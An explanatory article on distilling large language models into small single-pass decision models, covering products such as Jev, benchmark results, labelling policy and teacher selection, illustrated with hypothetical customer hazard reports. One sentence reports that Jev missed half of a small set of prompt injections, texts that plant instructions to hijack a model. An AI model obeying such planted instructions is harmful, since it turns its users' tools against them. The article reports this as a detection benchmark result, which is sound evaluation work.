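# Distilling large language models into small, fast decision models, and judging when to rely on them

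## What a distilled decision model is

A distilled decision model is a small neural network that has learned one kind of judgement from a much larger one. Its developer asks a large language model the same question, such as "Does this customer's message need urgent attention?", about many examples, then trains the small network to reproduce the answers. The large model is called the teacher, the small one is called the student, and the training is called distillation. In use, the student processes each new message once and returns a probability for every answer on a fixed list, without generating any text.

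A large language model makes many narrow decisions well, but a company that needs the same decision a million times a month has to pay and wait for each one, which makes a smaller, faster model attractive.

### Writing an answer and scoring answers

A language model of the familiar kind produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token the network processes the input together with everything written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the probability of an answer y to an input x as a product:

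p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A large language model runs its network T times, one after another, to generate an answer of T tokens. Software that needs only a yes or a no must then extract it from the text.

A decision model replaces the product with a single distribution. In the definition given by *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a study of the commercial decision model Jev, the caller supplies a state s (the text or record to judge), a question q and a set of options O, and the model returns p(o | s, q, O) for each option o after one run. The answer is the option with the highest probability, so it is always in O.

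The difference inside the network is smaller than this suggests, because an ordinary language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to turn two open-weight language models into decision models without any training. They gave each option a short code such as A or B, instructed the model to reply with only the code, and stopped it before it generated anything. They then kept the probabilities of the valid codes and rescaled them to add up to one. This discarded little of the probability from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, because in the median case 99.7% of it was already on valid codes. Other designs replace the output over the whole vocabulary with a small layer that produces one number per answer, a pattern that Roitman traces to BERT, a text-reading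 network from 2018.

Roitman also argues for decision models by counting how many times one would have to ask a text-writing model the same question to estimate its probability of "yes" from the share of yes answers. In the worst case, it takes 97 tries for a precision of ±0.10 and 9,604 for ±0.01. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison overstates the advantage of decision models, because anyone with access to the token probabilities can read the probability of "yes" in one pass, as Deußer and colleagues did. The count applies when a provider returns only text, or when the model reasons at length before it answers.

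### Three questions about one ticket

Suppose a customer writes: "The kettle I bought last week started smoking at the plug, so I've unplugged it. Can I have a refund?" Jev's interface, which other developers have since copied, allows three types of question about such a message. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, lists them as a yes/no question, a choice among up to 255 named options, and a score on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 levels. With made-up numbers, the output for the kettle might look like this:

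| Question | Allowed answers | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no: does the message report a physical hazard? | yes, no | 0.93 for yes |
| Choice: which team should get it? | product safety, returns, billing, delivery | 0.62, 0.31, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Ordered score: how soon does it need a reply? | 0 this week, 1 within two days, 2 today, 3 at once | 0.02, 0.10, 0.33, 0.55; score 2.41 |

The score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities: 0.10 + 2 × 0.33 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.41.

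Jev also returns a "confidence" with choices and scores. For a choice among K options whose top probability is p, Deußer and colleagues give the vendor's formula as (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), which runs from 0 when all options are equally likely to 1 when the model is certain. For the kettle's routing, the top probability is 0.62 but the confidence is 0.49. *What Can't Jev Decide?* uses "confidence" for the top probability, so the same threshold means different things on the two scales.

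TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation from Jev's maker, says that the model evaluates each question in isolation, so its answers can be inconsistent. For example, it could assign a message a hazard probability of 0.93 and also recommend sending it to billing. The surrounding software has to detect such conflicts.

Jev is a general decision model. Each request includes the question and the options, so a user can change either by editing a line of text. A narrow decision model has one question built in. Its output layer has a fixed number of outputs, such as two for "hazard" and "no hazard", so a company that wants a third category has to gather labels and train the model again. But a narrow model can be very small, and a team can test it thoroughly on its one task. Distillation can produce either type, though a company with one high-volume decision will usually distill a narrow model.

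### Teacher, student and labels

To train a student, a developer needs examples with target answers, called labels. A hard label is a single answer, such as "hazard" for the kettle message. A soft label gives a probability for every answer, such as 0.93 for hazard and 0.07 for no hazard. If another customer writes that a lamp "gets rather warm", the teacher might put hazard at 0.55. Both messages would get the hard label "hazard", but the soft labels show that the lamp is a borderline case, so a student trained on them can learn the boundary between hazard and no hazard from fewer examples.

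The method is older than language models. In *Model Compression*, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) applied it to ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers. Such an ensemble predicts better than any of its classifiers alone but takes too much memory and time for many uses. The researchers had an ensemble label a large set of artificial examples, then trained a single small neural network on those labels. The small network usually performed almost as well as the ensemble.

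*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named distillation and made soft labels central to it. In the paper's example of handwritten digits, a large network may be nearly certain that an image shows a 2 and still give "3" a far higher probability than "7". These small probabilities contain information about which other digits the image resembles. In the paper's experiment, the large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without the large network's soft labels and 74 when trained with them.

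The main change since then has been in the teacher. The teachers of 2006 and 2015 had learned from labelled examples of the task. A large language model can answer a question that nobody has collected data for, given a written description of what counts as a yes. Any company with a pile of old messages can therefore use distillation, but the student's targets may be wrong in ways nobody has checked. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, warns buyers that a decision model can inherit mistakes from the larger models used to train it.

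### An example with numbers: hazard reports

A hypothetical company receives 1,000,000 customer messages a month, and 10,000 of them report a physical hazard, such as the smoking kettle, so the base rate is 1%. The teacher, a large language model, catches 9,500 of the reports and wrongly flags 9,900 other messages.

| | Teacher flags | Teacher does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
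| No hazard | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The teacher misses 5% of true hazards (its miss rate) and flags 1% of harmless messages (its false-alarm rate). Because harmless messages outnumber hazards 99 to 1, slightly more than half of the messages it flags are harmless.

Accuracy and agreement are separate measures. Accuracy is the share of cases a model answers correctly, which is 98.96% for the teacher. Agreement, which researchers often call fidelity, is the share of cases on which the student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. A student with 100% agreement would also have an accuracy of 98.96%, and would repeat all 500 of the teacher's misses.

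When agreement is below 100%, it is only a rough guide to the student's accuracy. Suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 98% of a million messages and differs on the other 20,000, and the teacher is wrong on 10,400 of the million. If the student differs on all 10,400 of those and corrects them, it adds 9,600 errors of its own and reaches 99.04% accuracy, slightly better than its teacher. If it differs only where the teacher was right, it makes 30,400 errors and reaches 96.96%. Telling these cases apart requires finding out the true answers.

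Agreement with the teacher and accuracy can both be misleading when the target is rare. A student that never flagged anything would miss all 10,000 hazards, but it would still agree with the teacher on 98.06% of messages and be correct on 99%, a higher accuracy than the teacher's.

### The "fast thinking" label

Vendors call these products "System One" or "System 1" models, a term from psychology. According to Roitman, Stanovich and West drew on work going back to the 1970s when they introduced "System 1" for fast, automatic thought, such as recognising a face, and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought, such as long division. Daniel Kahneman then popularised the terms in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). TypeSafe AI advises users to ask for "gut-check" judgements, the kind a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to break anything harder into parts.

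Psychologists disagree about whether two distinct systems exist. Roitman cites Keren and Schul, who objected that the supposed features of each system do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. The terms also apply only loosely to machines. Roitman classes large language models as System 2, but notes that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that deep learning mainly does System 1 work. Roitman uses the terms only as an analogy for patterns of computation.

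A more important flaw in the analogy, for anyone deciding whether to rely on a student, is that a student has no slow mode of its own. Kahneman's two systems belong to the same person, who can stop and work out an answer that feels off. In an extract from his book published by Scientific American, he describes how System 2 sometimes takes over, "overruling the freewheeling impulses and associations of System 1". If a student gives the kettle message a hazard probability of 0.02, no second process in the network checks the message again. A larger model or a person can correct the error, but only if the engineers have built a way to send them doubtful cases.

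### The products of autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev and presented it as the first of a new class, although single-pass classifiers had been in common use for years. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), names the training method as "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". TypeSafe has not published the model's weights or training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether distillation played any part. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) preferred the plainer name "decision models", which has stuck. Within a week, Willison could already point to open-weight imitations, including Kev, which came in three sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

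After the launch, Mukkunnoth (2026) complained in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago* that the idea was not new. Mukkunnoth pointed to a March 2025 paper on predicting from a sales conversation whether the customer would buy, and offered Laya, a family of three open-weight models with 322 to 421 million parameters each. The complaint has some merit, because even the general form, in which the user supplies the categories, has precedents. Deußer and colleagues mention earlier work that classified text without task-specific training by testing whether one sentence follows from another. Jev's contribution looks more like a clean interface, low prices and good results across many tasks than a new principle.

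Larger companies followed within weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta, running on gpt-6-luna. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes using it to check conditions, select from fixed options and score against a rubric. These are Jev's three question types, as Willison noted in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), and the API accepts images as well as text. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 three days later. Srivastava (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, reports that Microsoft built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters, and that it had the highest accuracy in the company's own comparison on 36 benchmarks. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.1 on 18 November.

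These are all general decision models. A team thinking of distilling a narrow one should try them first, since a rented general model may already be good enough.

### A valid answer can still be wrong

A model that can only distribute probability over four teams will never invent a fifth or return a broken data structure, but it can still pick the wrong team. Almeida writes that Jev "*can't*" hallucinate, and Mukkunnoth says the same of Laya. That is true only of invented options and broken output. Most people who worry about hallucination worry about false answers that look true, and fixed options don't prevent those.

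Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,010 requests built from 37 public datasets, and it answered all but one, which was too long. Many of the answers were very good. For example, it correctly judged 96.5% of film reviews in one large collection as positive or negative. On a dataset of short texts with six emotions to choose from, it was right 58.5% of the time, partly because the dataset's labels come from hashtags and are unreliable. Unreliable labels don't explain its poor result on prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model with planted instructions. In a small set of 116 examples, Jev missed half of the injections with the cut-off at a probability of 0.5.

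Laya is a starker example. According to Mukkunnoth's own page, the English version was tested on 100 Khmer questions with 20 options each and answered none correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

A fixed list also causes errors when no option fits, because the model must still choose one. Developers can reduce these errors, but not eliminate them, by adding a "none of these" option. On a set of requests to a digital assistant, Jev picked that option for 77.6% of the requests that fitted none of the 150 listed purposes, and wrongly assigned each of the rest to a listed purpose.

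Such errors are harder to spot than errors in prose. A reader can check a paragraph of false reasoning, but Jev returns a number, and Willison objects that nobody can see which features of a message produced it. Even a trustworthy probability doesn't settle a single case. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, is a property of groups of predictions. When a well-calibrated model gives messages a hazard probability of 0.02, about one in fifty of them reports a hazard, but the output doesn't show which one.

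## Which decisions a small model can take over

A decision suits a small model when it has a fixed list of answers and the input contains the evidence for choosing among them. Future inputs must also resemble past ones, someone must be able to establish which answer was correct, and there must be enough cases to justify training the model.

The hypothetical company's hazard question meets these conditions fairly well. The answer is yes or no, and the kettle message itself mentions the smoke at the plug. Product-safety staff can read a sample of messages and settle which ones report a hazard, and a million messages a month is plenty. The weak point is stability, because a new product can fail in a way that no earlier customer described. Other questions about the same message do worse:

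- "What should we write back?" has no fixed list of answers.
- "Has this kettle model smoked before?" depends on the company's records, which the message does not contain.
- "Is this product on the current recall list?" can have a different right answer each week.
- "Is the customer being reasonable?" would divide the staff who had to check the answers.
- "Should we recall the kettle?" comes up too rarely to justify training anything.

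The company can fix some of these. If its software adds the product's fault history and the current recall list to the input, answering the second and third questions only requires reading the input.

Checking a small model's answers requires labels that the teacher did not write. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used a teacher to label the training data for a small safety classifier but never ran the teacher on the benchmark. If the teacher had also labeled the benchmark, every score would have measured agreement with the teacher instead of accuracy.

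### Where single-pass models keep up

The broadest comparison of decision models with language models is *System1-Arena*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026). It contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources and 138 interactive environments, and the researchers ran 30 models on it. Of the questions, 78,362 ask for a judgement about a given input, as the hazard question does. The rest concern the next move of a software agent, a game player or a robot. Some results on the judgement questions:

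| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | Median time | Cost per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reasons, then writes | 81.1% | 2.29 s | $10.38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | untrained open model, single pass | 73.9% | 0.06 s | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | decision model | 73.0% | 0.23 s | 316 GPU-seconds |
| Jev | decision model | 72.6% | 0.32 s | $0.052 |
| GPT-6 Luna | writes without reasoning | 71.2% | 1.28 s | $0.143 |
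| Laya (421M) | decision model | 44.5% | 0.14 s | 12 GPU-seconds |

The best decision models are about as accurate as a fast language model and answer in a quarter of the time or less. A language model that reasons before answering scores 8.5 points higher than Jev but costs about 200 times as much.

Laya's result matters most to anyone planning a very small student model. Another decision model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 50.3%. Models of this size do badly when they have to answer questions of every kind, so a company that wants one will have to train it for a single task.

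The averages combine kinds of question with very different results. On filtering and sorting batches of items, the best decision model was 0.6 points behind the best language model. The gap was 2.3 points on retrieval, 3.9 on dialogue, 4.7 on text classification, 9.7 on knowledge and 13.3 on forecasting, where one task is to predict whether natural gas or one of two kinds of crude oil will rise most in price over 90 days. Even Opus 5.5 got only 61.6% of the forecasting questions right. The gaps were just as wide for code (13.1 points) and structured data (12.2), though Chen and colleagues stress knowledge and forecasting.

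*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on JEVal, a benchmark of 11,257 English and Chinese cases from 36 datasets. Jev answered 78.4% correctly, against 80.9% for GPT-6 Luna, the most accurate of the 25 configurations. Two open 27-billion-parameter decision models ranked first and second on understanding long documents, where the answer is in the text. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best language model. That gap seems to come from GPT-6 Luna's greater knowledge. Lack of reasoning doesn't explain it, because GPT-6 Luna ranked first or second in all three fields without reasoning.

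GPT-6 Luna scored higher than Jev on JEVal but lower on System1-Arena, so a two-point difference between such models is weak evidence of how they will compare on a new task. Both benchmarks draw on public datasets, and the models may have been trained on some of them.

Evidence in the input helps less when the input is long. On one set of long documents, Duan and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. In a separate test, Jev and two language models all did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. A year of correspondence with a customer might be long enough to cause these problems, though a forty-word message is not.

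### How much reasoning fits into one pass

Some decisions seem to need thought even when all the evidence is present. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested whether a model could be trained to make such decisions without writing out its reasoning. They used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The teacher followed a reasoning procedure, and the researchers trained the student on only the teacher's final answers. They usually kept only answers that stayed the same when they repeated the task or reordered the options.

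| Procedure and task | Direct answer | With the procedure | Direct answer after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase the question, then answer: join the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase the question, then answer: track coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Remove irrelevant or biased text, then answer: trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
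| Score two replies on several criteria, then combine: agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Work step by step: school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The model learned three of the four procedures and in most cases outperformed its teacher. When judging replies, it used four tokens per case instead of about 2,100. Step-by-step mathematics did not transfer.

Duan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, based on a model they trained to give, in one pass, the answers it had reached by reasoning. On recognising a user's intent, classifying emotions and spotting harmful requests, the trained model kept most of the gain from reasoning, but on two sets of hard exam questions it kept a quarter or less. They argue that reasoning on the first three tasks mostly compares how well the evidence supports each answer, which a model can learn to do in one pass. Exam questions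 often require intermediate results, such as a number needed for the next calculation, and a single pass doesn't reproduce them. Jev shows the same limit in simple division. On 100 problems with answers close to a rounding boundary, it chose the right whole number 44 times but came within one of it 97 times. The language model Qwen3.8-27B got 53 right without reasoning and 98 with it.

Later work has weakened the result on school mathematics but not overturned it. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model than Llama-2-70B, to skip its reasoning on the same collection of problems. It scored about 92%, compared with 94% with full reasoning, and wrote an eighth as many tokens. But it had already scored 86% without reasoning before the training, so most of the progress since 2024 came from better starting models. The trained model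 also still writes a solution of about 300 tokens instead of answering in a single pass.

Their second task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The model scored 92% with full reasoning. After the same method was used to train it to skip all reasoning, it scored 12%, worse than the 29% it scored without reasoning before training. A version given ordinary training on the finished solutions scored 88.7% on networks like those in the training data, but only 11.4% on harder ones. A team that tested this version only on familiar cases would have concluded that it worked, which is why it matters so much whether the inputs stay similar to the training data.

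Judging whether a message reports a hazard mostly requires weighing evidence, so a small model should be able to do it in one pass. Ordinary software should calculate a refund that depends on the price, the discount and the days since delivery.

### Long sequences of decisions

Results get much worse when a model must make many decisions in a row and each decision changes the situation it faces next. Chen and colleagues tested this in web shops, customer service, coding, games and robotics, and report success rates over 127 of the 138 environments. The best large open model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time. Four small decision models, with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, succeeded at most 3.1% of the time.

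For completing interactive tasks, size seems to matter more than the form of the output. The open language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also completed less than 6% of these tasks, while Decision-2.0-Vega-27B completed 26.5%. Accuracy on single steps predicted task completion poorly. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B each chose the right next step in 67.8% of recorded cases, but completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the interactive tasks, respectively.

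A line of arithmetic shows why small differences grow. Suppose a task takes 13 decisions, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing correctly is then p¹³:

0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77, but 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

One point of reliability per decision costs ten points of success over the whole task.

Duan and colleagues measured a loss of about this size on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, with about 13 turns per conversation. In the original agent, one language model chose each action and wrote the text. When Jev chose the actions and the language model only filled in the details, the median conversation time fell from 267 to 161 seconds, but the success rate also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%. The slowest conversations took longer, with the 95th percentile rising from 696 to 816 seconds,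 because the agent repeated lookups and tried to recover from mistakes.

The match with the arithmetic is only suggestive. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that agents can't recover from them, but real agents can recover from some errors, and one bad action can make the next more likely. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to accumulating errors. But when they reviewed the conversations, they also found empty responses caused by the way the two models were connected. They did not establish which problem caused more of the loss, and they ran each task once.

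The hazard question doesn't have this problem as long as the model makes only one decision per message, followed by a person or a simple routing step. If a company uses one student model to identify the product, another to approve the refund and a third to close the case, it should measure how often the whole sequence comes out right.

### Whether narrow students match their teachers

The most favourable figures come from a vendor, distil labs, whose product uses a teacher model to generate training examples and trains a student on them. In *Machine Learning Without Data*, Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues at the company report that a student with 3 billion parameters matched or beat its 70-billion-parameter teacher on nine of ten datasets. In question classification, the student scored 92% and the teacher 85%. The exception was Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests with many similar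 categories, where the student scored 89.5% and the teacher 91%. With a different pair of models, the student matched or beat the teacher on seven of eight datasets, again all but Banking77. Only four of the ten tasks were classification, and the students wrote their answers as text.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess project that needed written claims about millions of games. Its developers trained student models for 65 minutes each on labels from Gemma-4-31B and tested them on 384 new games. The game records contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels, 4.7% of those from a student with 1 billion parameters and 5.4% of those from one with 270 million. After correction for chance, the larger student's agreement with the teacher was 94% of the agreement between two runs of the teacher. These students also write text, and their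 close match to the teacher included a similar error rate.

*Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (2025) describes a closer parallel to the hazard model. After about two minutes of training, a student with only 66 million parameters chose the expected answer from three options in 114 of 115 test cases. With so few cases, however, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 5%.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) gives the best reason for caution about replacing a large model with a small one. It reports on students with about 0.6 billion parameters that label articles by urgency, among other things. The student got 72.4% of the urgency labels right and the teacher 67.7%, but always answering "evergreen" would have beaten both, because about 74% of the articles belonged to that category. No model reliably found the "breaking" articles, of which the test contained only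 six. Averaged over the classification tasks, training a small model did slightly worse than prompting one (55.3% against 58.5%). The trained model's average also ranged from 46.9% to 64.5% between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a small student to match its teacher on the common cases of a well-defined task, but this still needs to be tested. None of these results shows that a student matches its teacher on a target as rare as hazard reports.

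### The alternatives

Distilling a student is one of several ways to make decisions cheaply. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them on the same large workloads. One workload consisted of 2.62 million pairs of a shopping search and a product, and the task was to classify each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The score below averages over the four categories and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases; 1 is perfect.

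| Method | Score | Cost for all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 answers every pair | 0.609 | $17,273 |
| Jev answers every pair | 0.531 | $105 |
| Claude Opus 5 builds its own cheap solution | 0.499 | $26 |

The researchers estimated the first two rows from 1,000 pairs. For the third row, the model worked as an agent with a fixed budget and could train a small network or write a program. The cost covers the model's tokens. The model also had a graphics processor for up to ten hours.

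The savings are large, but quality usually drops a lot too. Across ten models and three tasks, 48 of 60 agent-built solutions scored clearly lower than the same model did when it answered each case itself. Sonthalia and colleagues compared these solutions with a plain distillation script that wasn't adjusted for the task. A cheap language model labeled as many examples as the same token budget allowed, and two students with 360 and 600 million parameters were trained on those labels. The better student beat 31 of the 60 agent-built solutions.

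For the hazard question, the company has these options besides distilling:

| Option | Attraction | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt the large model for every message | highest accuracy on hard cases; nothing to train | price and waiting time |
| Rent a general decision model | works the same day; the question is easy to change | a fee for every message; messages leave the company; the vendor can change the model |
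| Read answers off an untrained open model | no training; runs on the company's own hardware | good results need a large model; poor probabilities |
| Train on human labels | no teacher errors to copy | slow and expensive when the target is rare |
| Write a rule | almost free; anyone can see why it flagged a message | misses unexpected wording |

Teams often overlook the third option. In System1-Arena, Gemma-4-31B was slightly more accurate than Jev without any training for decisions. But Gemma gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, so its probabilities are of little use for picking out doubtful messages. The method also fails with very small models such as Qwen3-0.6B, which got 39.2% right.

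Human labels are the natural choice when a company already has them, for instance because staff have marked hazard reports for years. Starting from nothing is harder, because if staff label 10,000 randomly chosen messages, only about 100 will report a hazard, which is very few to learn from. The company needs some human labels in any case to measure accuracy.

A rule that flags "smoke", "burn" and "shock" would catch the kettle message. It would also flag a message about a smoke-grey kettle and miss one saying that the plug had "gone black". Still, a rule can run alongside a student and catch messages that the student misses.

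It makes sense to try the cheap options first. Within days, the company can collect a test set of messages that staff have labelled, including plenty of known hazards, and run the rule, a rented decision model and an open model with no extra training on it. Distilling is worthwhile if none of them is accurate enough at an acceptable price, or if the messages may not leave the company and the open model that works is too large to run a million times a month. It saves money only once the savings on each message add up to more than the cost of building the student.

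## Choosing the teacher and building the training set

Product-safety staff and the teacher have to answer the same question, so the first step is to write a policy that both can follow. The question "Does the message report a physical hazard?" has no clear answer for many messages. One customer asks whether a kettle could catch fire, another got a shock a year ago, and a third has a lamp that "gets rather warm". The policy should define a hazard, include an example of each of these types with the correct answer, and give a default answer for doubtful messages. The same text can then be used as the staff's instructions and the core of the teacher's prompt.

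Next, two employees independently label the same few hundred messages without seeing the teacher's answers. Since 300 random messages contain only about three hazards, the company has to add known hazards from its safety records, as well as harmless messages that look like hazards, such as the one about the smoke-grey kettle. It should measure the teacher's false-alarm rate on the random messages only, because the hand-picked ones are harder than usual.

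When the two labellers disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the policy is unclear. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), on classifiers that enforce content rules, treats split votes as a sign that a type of case needs expert review or clearer policy wording. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues at Google (2026) describe further checks on labels for a filter that blocks ads that become offensive when shown next to a particular search. They took majority votes, periodically tested the labellers on unambiguous examples, kept labels only from those who scored well, and had experts review likely mistakes.

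### Measuring the teacher

With a target this rare, two people who each flagged 1% of messages at random would agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, use kappa for ad safety at Google because policy experts disagree too often for anyone to treat one answer as the truth.

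The hazard teacher is correct on 98.96% of messages, but chance would give 97.1%, so its kappa against the true answers is only 0.64. If half the messages in the test set were hazards, its kappa would be 0.94 with the same error rates. Kappas are therefore comparable only between sets with a similar share of hazards.

An agreement figure without a base rate can mislead in the same way. Google reports that at InstaLILY AI, which matches search queries to spare parts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels agreed with human experts 94% of the time. The prompt had the model examine each part's brand, category and compatibility, among other things. Agreement of 94% may be excellent for spare parts, but on the hazard question a model that never flagged anything would score above 94%.

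The company should also check whether the teacher gives the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the options are reversed. Models are often sensitive to such changes. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Releasing the Inner Jev* that, even after training, a decision model with 4 billion parameters changed its answer on about 6% of choice and yes/no questions when they reversed the options. Sorting the options into a fixed order removes this variation, but that order may still bias the answers.

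An unstable teacher limits how closely any student can match it. If the teacher flags a message in seven runs out of ten, two of its runs agree on that message only 58% of the time, and the best possible student agrees with a single run 70% of the time. A stable teacher can still be wrong. If it overlooks "the plug has gone black" every time, only a comparison with the human labels will reveal the error.

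These measurements can also guide the choice of prompt. *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes trying several prompts on the teacher and keeping the one that scored best on an evaluation set. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, got a long prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the students learned to give the same answers from a short one. A narrow student needs no instructions, because its question never changes. If the company compares many prompts, it should choose the best one on half of the labelled messages and score it again on the other half, since its score on the first half will be partly luck.

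A teacher can be smaller than its student. Geuter and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to label training data for several students, including one with 31 billion parameters. The teacher's advantage was that it could reason before answering.

### What to record from the teacher

The teacher's judgement can reach the student in three forms:

| Form | Cost per message | Requirement | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
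| Hard label | one answer | any provider | how close the decision was |
| Token probabilities | one pass, if the teacher doesn't reason first | access to the probabilities | the benefit of reasoning, unless the teacher reasons first |
| Average over repeated answers | several answers | any provider | fine gradations: five yes/no answers allow only six values |

Hard labels are the simplest option. Shirgaonkar and colleagues considered soft labels more informative but used hard labels because commercial fine-tuning services accept training examples with a single answer and don't let customers change how training uses them.

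Token probabilities are quick to collect from an open-weight teacher. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, a family of open decision models, labelled 3.4 million questions with a 27-billion-parameter model in 4.5 hours on 22 graphics processors. But the raw probabilities can be overconfident. Geuter and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B without further training and had to divide its yes/no scores by 7.2 to make the resulting probabilities match its accuracy, which turns a probability of 0.999 into about 0.72. A student trained on the raw probabilities would learn the overconfidence.

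Averaging repeated answers captures the variation between different lines of reasoning, but each repeat adds to the cost. Allahyar and colleagues used reasoning selectively. If their teacher gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.8 without reasoning, they kept that distribution. Otherwise they averaged it with the distribution after reasoning. The kettle message, at 0.93, would keep its label. If reasoning raised the lamp message from 0.55 to 0.85, its label would become 0.70.

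Soft labels seem to matter less for these students than they did for Hinton's digit network. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.2% when Allahyar and colleagues replaced correct answers with soft labels, but that gain is within the variation between training runs. Geuter and colleagues found no measurable loss when they converted an earlier training set to hard labels (0.2 points, give or take 2.1), though the test was weak because only 28% of the set had soft labels. Still, a team whose provider returns only text should try hard labels before paying for dozens of repeats per message to estimate soft ones.

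### Combining several teachers

Different models are good at different tasks, so several teachers might produce better labels than one. For the final stage of GLiDE's training, Allahyar and colleagues combined existing decision models, an earlier version of their own model and a further labelling model. They multiplied the teachers' probabilities for each answer k, after raising each to a power, and rescaled the results to add up to one:

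q(k) ∝ p₁(k)^λ₁ · p₂(k)^λ₂ · … · p_T(k)^λ_T

The weight λ sets how much a teacher influences the pooled probability. If two teachers give a message hazard probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each has a weight of 0.5, the pooled probability is 0.79. A weight of 0 removes a teacher. The researchers allowed weights up to 4 and fitted them separately for each family of tasks. They chose the values that made the correct answers most probable on a held-out 5% of the training data.

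GLiDE also checked the pooled labels against known answers and corrected the wrong ones. This brought no clear gain, since the student improved by no more than the difference between two training runs with different random starts. The correction may have been largely redundant because training already rewarded the known correct answer alongside the teachers' distribution, so the result doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless.

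For a single yes/no question, pooling teachers seems worth trying only late in the project. Each extra teacher adds to the cost, and fitting the weights requires trusted labels, which are scarce for hazards. A second teacher is more useful for labeling a sample of messages. Staff can then check the messages on which the two teachers disagree, although this won't reveal errors that both teachers make.

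### Where the messages come from

Production logs are the natural source of training examples because they match the inputs the student will receive, including typing errors and odd requests. But existing systems may have removed the most useful cases. Kumar and colleagues sampled ads that users saw and ads that earlier filters had rejected, because a model trained only on the first group would have no examples of the offensive ads those filters caught. If the company already diverts messages containing "burn" to a separate inbox, it has to sample that inbox as well.

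A team without logs can have the teacher write training examples. Golebiowski and colleagues start from 10 to 50 real examples and vary properties such as the difficulty and the intended answer, because a model told only to write more of the same tends to repeat itself. They aim for about 10,000 examples per task, which worked better than 5,000 and about as well as 15,000. Their student scored 92% on question classification, compared with 81% for a student trained on only the real examples.

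That comparison shows that generated messages are better than almost no messages, but not that they can replace thousands of real ones. The company's automatic filters also discard examples that are unusually short or long compared with the real ones, or that share too little wording with any accepted example. For hazard reports, these filters could remove a two-word message ("it's smoking") or the first description of a new kind of failure.

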